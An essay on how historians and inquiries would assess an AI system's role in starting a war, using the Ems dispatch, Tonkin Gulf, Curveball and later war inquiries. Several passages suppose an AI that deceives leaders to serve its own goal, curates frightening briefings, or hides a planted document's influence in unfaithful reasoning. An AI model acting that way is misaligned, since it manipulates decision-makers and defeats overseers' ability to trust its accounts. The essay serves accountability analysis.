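If a war followed an AI system's advice, historians would try to explain why it began, and governments might appoint an inquiry to do the same, even if no court ever heard a claim. Historians can discuss people and things that no court could put on trial, and they can give more than one answer. They have studied earlier wars in which leaders acted on an edited telegram, a misread intercept or an invented account of secret laboratories. These are the closest precedents for a leader who acts on a machine's output.

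### Trigger, underlying cause and pretext

An underlying cause of a war is a lasting condition that makes leaders willing to fight, such as a rivalry or a disputed border. A trigger is the event that leads them to fight when they do. A pretext is a reason leaders give in public but that did not motivate them. The Greek historian Thucydides made a similar distinction in the fifth century BC. He described the complaints Athens and Sparta made against each other, but thought the truest cause of their war was Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power.

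A historian can classify a false report by asking what leaders would have done without it. The report was a trigger if they would have stayed at peace for the time being, and probably a pretext if they would have found another justification and attacked anyway. The best evidence is usually what they said in private before the report arrived, and whether they believed the report.

The same report can be a pretext for one person and a real reason for another. For example, a president who has already decided on war may use a false report about a ship to win over legislators, who believe it and vote for war because of it. Anyone who asks whether an AI system's output was a trigger or a pretext therefore has to say whose decision they mean.

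An AI system could also supply an underlying cause of a war. For example, a system might spend a year selecting frightening stories for a president's briefings. If the president then orders an attack when a ship appears, the ship's appearance is the trigger, but the system produced the fear that made the president willing to attack.

### Causing a free act

Criminal lawyers have usually held that a person's free and informed decision ends the causal role of anyone who acted earlier. Historians, however, routinely say that such decisions were caused by other people, for example that a speech caused a revolt, without implying that the rebels had no choice. The philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood, in *On the So-Called Idea of Causation* (1938, reprinted in 2014), called the historians' sense of "cause" the only proper one.

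*Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation* (Popa, 2016) sets out Collingwood's definition of one sense of "cause", in which the effect is something that a responsible person freely chooses to do, and causing it means giving that person a motive to do it. One of Collingwood's examples was a newspaper headline saying that a politician's speech had caused the House of Commons to adjourn. The Speaker heard the speech and freely decided to adjourn.

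On this account, the system in the argued advice case caused the war, because it gave the leader a motive for attacking. The lawyer who says the leader's free order ended the system's causal role is using "cause" differently. The historian is asking why the leader ordered the killing and the lawyer is asking who should answer for it, so both can be right even if they disagree about whether the system caused the war.

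Collingwood also described two other senses of "cause". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006), practical sciences such as medicine and engineering treat a cause as something we can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent its effect. An engineer investigating the same war would look for something to fix, such as a model's tendency to omit arguments against an attack. In the theoretical sciences, a cause is an event that is both necessary and sufficient for its effect. Hardly any advice causes a war in that sense, because leaders can refuse it.

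Popa explains that a cause of a free act has two elements, a situation that the person believes to exist and a purpose. If someone cancels a trip after hearing a forecast of snow, the reason is the expected storm and the wish to avoid it, whether or not the storm arrives. Similarly, a false report about a ship can cause a strike if the commander believes it and wants to stop the cargo. In the argued advice case, the system describes a real situation and also shows the leader how an attack would serve the leader's existing purpose of saving lives.

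Collingwood's definition does not require the cause to be a person, so a chatbot's output can qualify. But the definition is broad. The captain who chose the ship's route also gave the commander part of a motive, and nobody would say that the captain started the war. Being a cause in this sense therefore does not by itself imply blame, and the historian still has to show that the leader acted on the motive the system supplied.

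### The Ems dispatch

In July 1870, a German prince gave up his candidacy for the Spanish throne after French protests. On 13 July, the French ambassador approached King Wilhelm I of Prussia in the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise never to support the candidacy again. The king refused. He later sent an aide to say that he had nothing more to tell the ambassador.

The king's staff telegraphed an account to Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, who shortened it and gave it to the press. He invented nothing, but his cuts made it sound as though the king had snubbed the ambassador. A French translation made the insult worse by rendering "Adjutant", the German word for the aide, as "adjudant", a French rank below officer. France declared war on 19 July.

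Bismarck's version misled the French public more than the French ministers, who were also receiving the ambassador's reports. The French foreign minister, the duc de Gramont, had threatened Prussia in parliament a week before the meeting at Ems. Bismarck also wanted a confrontation, and wrote in his memoirs that he had expected the text to work on the French like a red rag on a bull.

Historians generally treat the dispatch as a trigger but still disagree about who wanted the war. Eberhard Kolb put most of the responsibility on the French government. Josef Becker argued that Bismarck had promoted the prince's candidacy to provoke France. In Collingwood's sense, Bismarck caused the French declaration of war by giving people a motive for it, although the French government made it freely.

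The dispatch resembles the planted advice case, except that the French knew the text came from Berlin. Ordinary summaries are a more worrying comparison, because an AI system that condenses a long diplomatic cable might drop the courtesies and keep the refusal, as Bismarck did, even if no one wanted a war. An investigator who checked the summary sentence by sentence would find nothing false in it.

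### The attack that did not happen

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, which was gathering intelligence in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, in stormy weather, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack and fired more than 370 shells at radar targets. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) recounts that James Stockdale, a navy pilot who searched the area for over 90 minutes, saw no boats.

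The surviving messages let historians follow the decision almost hour by hour. At 1.27 p.m. in Washington, officials received a cable from Captain John Herrick, the senior officer on the *Maddox*. He blamed many of the reports on freak weather and "overeager sonarmen", and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. About 80 minutes later, he cabled again to say he was certain the original ambush had been real. Shortly after four, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked Admiral Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, whether there might have been no attack. Sharp admitted there was a slight possibility and recommended waiting.

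An intercepted North Vietnamese message then seemed to settle the question, because it described a battle in which the writer's side had lost two men. At 11.36 p.m., President Lyndon Johnson announced air strikes on television. Three days later, Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, which he later used as authority for a much larger war.

In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, examined the intercepts and concluded that nobody had attacked the destroyers on 4 August. The North Vietnamese navy had spent the night salvaging boats damaged two days earlier and did not know exactly where the American ships were. The decisive report of the battle was a translation that combined two unrelated messages.

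Hanyok also found that NSA staff had left nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts out of their reports and passed on only those that supported the story of an attack. He thought they were trying to back up the navy's claim, and wrote that they had taken real fragments out of context but had not manufactured evidence. The Naval Institute's article overstates his findings by saying he concluded that some intercepts were falsified. NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), a reply from within the agency, was convinced by his argument that there was no attack.

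In *Tonkin Gulf and the Escalation of the Vietnam War*, revised in 2019, Moïse agrees that there was no attack, and calls the original report "a genuine mistake" rather than a concocted excuse. The real battle on 2 August had led the sailors to expect another. This resembles the mistaken report case, with the radar and the translators in place of the chatbot.

The administration was already inclined to use more force. It was backing South Vietnamese raids on North Vietnam's coast, and Hanyok notes that the plan for those raids ended with a possible bombing campaign. According to the Naval Institute's article, war would probably have come anyway. Hanyok finds it hard to imagine Johnson ordering the air strikes of 5 August without the intercepts. Both judgements can be right, because the false report may have been necessary for those strikes but not for the war that followed.

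McNamara also misled Congress about South Vietnamese raids, a matter unrelated to the intercepts. He told senators that the navy was not aware of any, although he had privately told Johnson that the raids had undoubtedly influenced the North Vietnamese before the attack on 2 August. If an AI system had mistranslated the intercepts, its error would have explained why McNamara believed in the second attack, but not why he concealed the raids.

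### Curveball

The false information that preceded the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 built up over years, whereas the Tonkin report was sudden. Much of the most vivid information came from one Iraqi, whom American intelligence called Curveball. He told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons.

The 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had appointed, found that Curveball had made up his claims about the alleged laboratories and had supplied virtually all of the information on them. Defence officials had failed to vet him, and CIA analysts had trusted him too much because his stories fitted what they already believed. The analysts had come to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them.

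Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the laboratories to the UN Security Council shortly before the war. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, notes that his claim about biological weapons relied mainly on Curveball. Bush cited the laboratories in at least four speeches and statements before the invasion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*.

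Investigators still cannot say with confidence who knew about the doubts. The WMD Commission found that the doubts never reached Powell, who was trying to remove questionable claims from his speech. An officer recalled calling George Tenet, the head of the CIA, around midnight before the speech to warn him against using Curveball. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Tenet supposedly answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet told the commission that he did not remember any such warning, and nobody seems to have recorded the call.

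Some evidence suggests that Bush was interested in attacking Iraq well before Curveball's claims became part of the public case for war. According to War Is Crime's *Piecing together the story of the weapons that weren't*, Bush's first treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, recalled that the president ordered a study of possible military action at an early cabinet meeting. That order does not show that Bush had decided on war. But American intelligence also wrongly claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and probably had chemical weapons, so the administration could have argued for war without Curveball.

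Later investigators agree that the laboratories did not exist, but disagree about whether the story was a motive for Bush or a pretext. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. It had no authority to investigate how leaders had used those judgements, according to a line from its report reproduced in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. Legislators and members of the public who believed Powell could have supported the war because of the story, whatever Bush's motives were.

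In 2011, Curveball told the *Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein. If that is true, he resembles an AI system that deceives people because a war would serve its own goal. But he was seeking asylum in Germany when he told his story, so he may have lied in order to stay there and later claimed a more flattering motive.

The commission's criticism of the president's daily intelligence brief also applies to AI. The brief's short articles left little room to express doubt, and repeated articles on a subject seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source. An AI system that reworded the same false claim each morning would make that problem worse.

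### Two inquiries into the start of a war

Official inquiries are limited to the question that governments give them. In August 2008, Georgia and Russia fought a five-day war over South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. The European Union appointed the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia, led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini, to investigate the war's origins and legality.

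The EU mission that investigated the 2008 war between Georgia and Russia found that large-scale fighting began when Georgian forces shelled the town of Tskhinvali on the night of 7 August, but called this "only the culminating point of a long period of increasing tensions". It judged the shelling illegal because it was neither necessary nor proportionate, even as a defence of Georgian villages. It also found that Russia could lawfully defend its peacekeepers, but that much of Russia's later advance into Georgia was illegal and Georgia could lawfully resist it. The mission declined to assign overall responsibility for the war to one side. Georgian and Russian officials each welcomed the findings that supported their side, according to EurasiaNet's *EU report pins blame on both Georgia and Russia for 2008 war* (2009).

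A Georgian general first said the attack was meant to restore constitutional order in South Ossetia. The government later disowned his statement and said it had been responding to a Russian invasion. The mission could not confirm a large-scale Russian incursion before the shelling, and it based its legal conclusion on the absence of a Russian attack rather than on what Georgian leaders believed.

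Suppose an AI system had falsely told Georgia's president that a Russian column was on its way. By the mission's reasoning, the shelling would still have been illegal. But an account of the war's origins would have had to include the false report and address whether the president believed it.

Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a border war from 1998 to 2000 that killed 70,000 to 80,000 people, according to Opinio Juris' *Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission Finds Eritrean Liability for Start of Conflict* (2005). Under their peace agreement, an independent body was supposed to investigate the war's origins, including incidents that might have caused a misunderstanding about the border. The two governments set up a separate Claims Commission to decide legal claims.

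In its *Partial Award* (2005), the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held that Eritrea had broken the UN Charter on 12 May 1998, when at least two brigades with tanks and artillery attacked the town of Badme and nearby areas. Eritrea argued that Ethiopian forces had killed eight of its soldiers a few days earlier. The commission ruled that small border clashes, even deadly ones, do not amount to an armed attack that justifies self-defence. Eritrea also argued that the territory was its own, but the commission held that even a valid claim would not have made the attack lawful.

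The commission did not find that Eritrea had planned the whole war. Ethiopia said attacks elsewhere along the border over the following month were part of a coordinated offensive, but failed to prove this. The commissioners thought those attacks might instead have been responses to the fighting as it developed.

The commissioners also stressed that the legality of the attack and the origins of the war were different questions. The headline on Opinio Juris, a law blog, blurs this distinction by describing the ruling as about the "start of conflict". As far as the commissioners knew, nobody ever set up the body that was meant to study the origins. If a false AI report had made one side fear an invasion, that body would have been the one to examine it. After a war involving AI advice, a similar arrangement could produce a clear ruling about which state broke the law without anyone examining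 the AI system.

### The records an investigator would need

A future inquiry would need more than the finished intelligence report. The table lists the most important records and what each could help establish.

| Record | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation with the system, including any hidden instructions | Whether the human or the system first proposed force |
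| The first output and every later version | Whether the system made the error or somebody added it while editing |
| The exact model, its settings and any connected tools | Whether investigators can reproduce the output |
| The source documents and data as they stood that day | Whether the system misread good evidence or accurately reported false or planted evidence |
| Logs of who opened the report and when | Whether the leader could have seen it before deciding |
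| Minutes, drafts and orders from before the advice arrived | Whether the leader had already decided |

A single missing record can leave an important question open. Hanyok could not find the original Vietnamese text behind the supposed battle report of 4 August 1964. He had two English translations with critical differences, but could not determine why they differed or why the NSA had combined two messages. The public has even less to work with in the Chinese ship incident, because it does not know which chatbot was involved.

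Companies also update and retire models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep its publicly released models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, for at least as long as the company exists. An investigator would still need the instructions, documents and software that a defence ministry had connected to the model.

Access logs can show that an aide opened a report at 4.10 p.m. and that the president gave the order at 4.30, but not whether the president read the report, believed it or cared about it. Notes of what the president said in those twenty minutes would be more useful.

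### Rerunning the system

If the right records survive, an investigator can put the same question to the same chatbot a thousand times, which no historian of the Ems dispatch could do with a human adviser. If the chatbot misidentifies the cargo in 900 of those runs, ordinary testing should have exposed the fault, but if it does so in only two, the error was a rare accident.

Investigators may be unable to reproduce an AI system's output exactly. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off. They got 80 different answers, because the way a server groups requests can slightly alter the calculations. They also showed how to remove this variation, but an investigator can't assume that a military system used their fix. Rerunning a system is therefore a more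 reliable way to estimate how likely an output was than to explain why it appeared on a particular day.

Investigators can learn more by changing one thing at a time. For example, they could remove a suspicious document and see whether the system still recommends a strike. If the recommendation depended on a single file planted by an outsider, this would be strong evidence that the tampering mattered.

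Historians and inquiries cannot rerun a commander's decision to see whether a correct report would have changed it. By the time of an inquiry, the commander knows that the report was false and that people died, and may not remember accurately what seemed likely beforehand. In a study published in 1975, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. After the trips, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Other officers could read the same report in an exercise, but their reactions would show how similar officers tend to behave, not what this commander would have done with a correct report.

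Suppose an AI system identifies a ship correctly in 970 of 1,000 reruns, and every officer in an exercise holds fire after reading a correct identification. These results would make it likely that the system's original misidentification caused the strike. But a private message showing that the commander had wanted to attack the ship since the previous week may be better evidence than all of the reruns.

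### The system's own explanation

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can omit what influenced the answer, so it may be an incomplete record of their motives. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

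A model that advised a strike because of a planted document might therefore give a page of plausible military reasons without mentioning the document. If investigators asked it afterwards why it recommended the strike, the answer would be even less reliable, because the model would generate a new explanation that might have little to do with how it produced the advice. The original reasoning can still be useful evidence. Investigators should take a plan to forge a message seriously if they find one there, but the absence of such a plan doesn't show that the system was honest.

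Historians face a similar problem with people. Bismarck had reasons to exaggerate his cleverness in his memoirs, and Curveball had reasons to make his motives sound better than they were. Historians usually give more weight to what people wrote before they knew the outcome, and to admissions that harmed the person making them. The second test is harder to apply to an AI system because it is unclear what would count as an admission against its interests.

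### Secrecy and the temptation to blame the machine

Governments control most of the evidence about their own decisions to go to war. Hanyok's study appeared in a classified journal in 2001, and the public could not read it until 2005. According to a *New York Times* report cited by the National Security Archive, senior NSA officials feared that releasing it would invite uncomfortable comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq. The Georgia mission had no access to intelligence reports or to satellite images from intelligence sources.

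Officials may also resist admitting an error to their own superiors. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington think tank, quotes the WMD Commission's finding that the CIA was reluctant in late 2003 to concede that Curveball had lied, because it worried about how this would look to its own leaders and to "downtown", meaning the White House.

Leaders can blame a war on an AI system, which cannot dispute their account. A president who had wanted a war for months could release a chatbot's false report and keep secret the earlier orders to prepare an attack. Every published document would be genuine, but the public would mistake a pretext for a trigger. The company that built the chatbot might want to release the earlier orders, but it probably wouldn't have them.

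Leaders may also hide a system's part in a decision to avoid looking as though they took orders from software, or to avoid revealing to an adversary how they use it. An official account is therefore weak evidence of how much the AI influenced the decision, whether it leaves the AI out or gives it a prominent role.

An agency could make later tampering easier to detect by giving an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of each log as soon as the log was made. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the log. It reveals nothing about the log's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the log. Fingerprints would not help with conversations that nobody logged, and they would not have corrected the NSA's reports on Tonkin, in which the main problem was what the staff left out.
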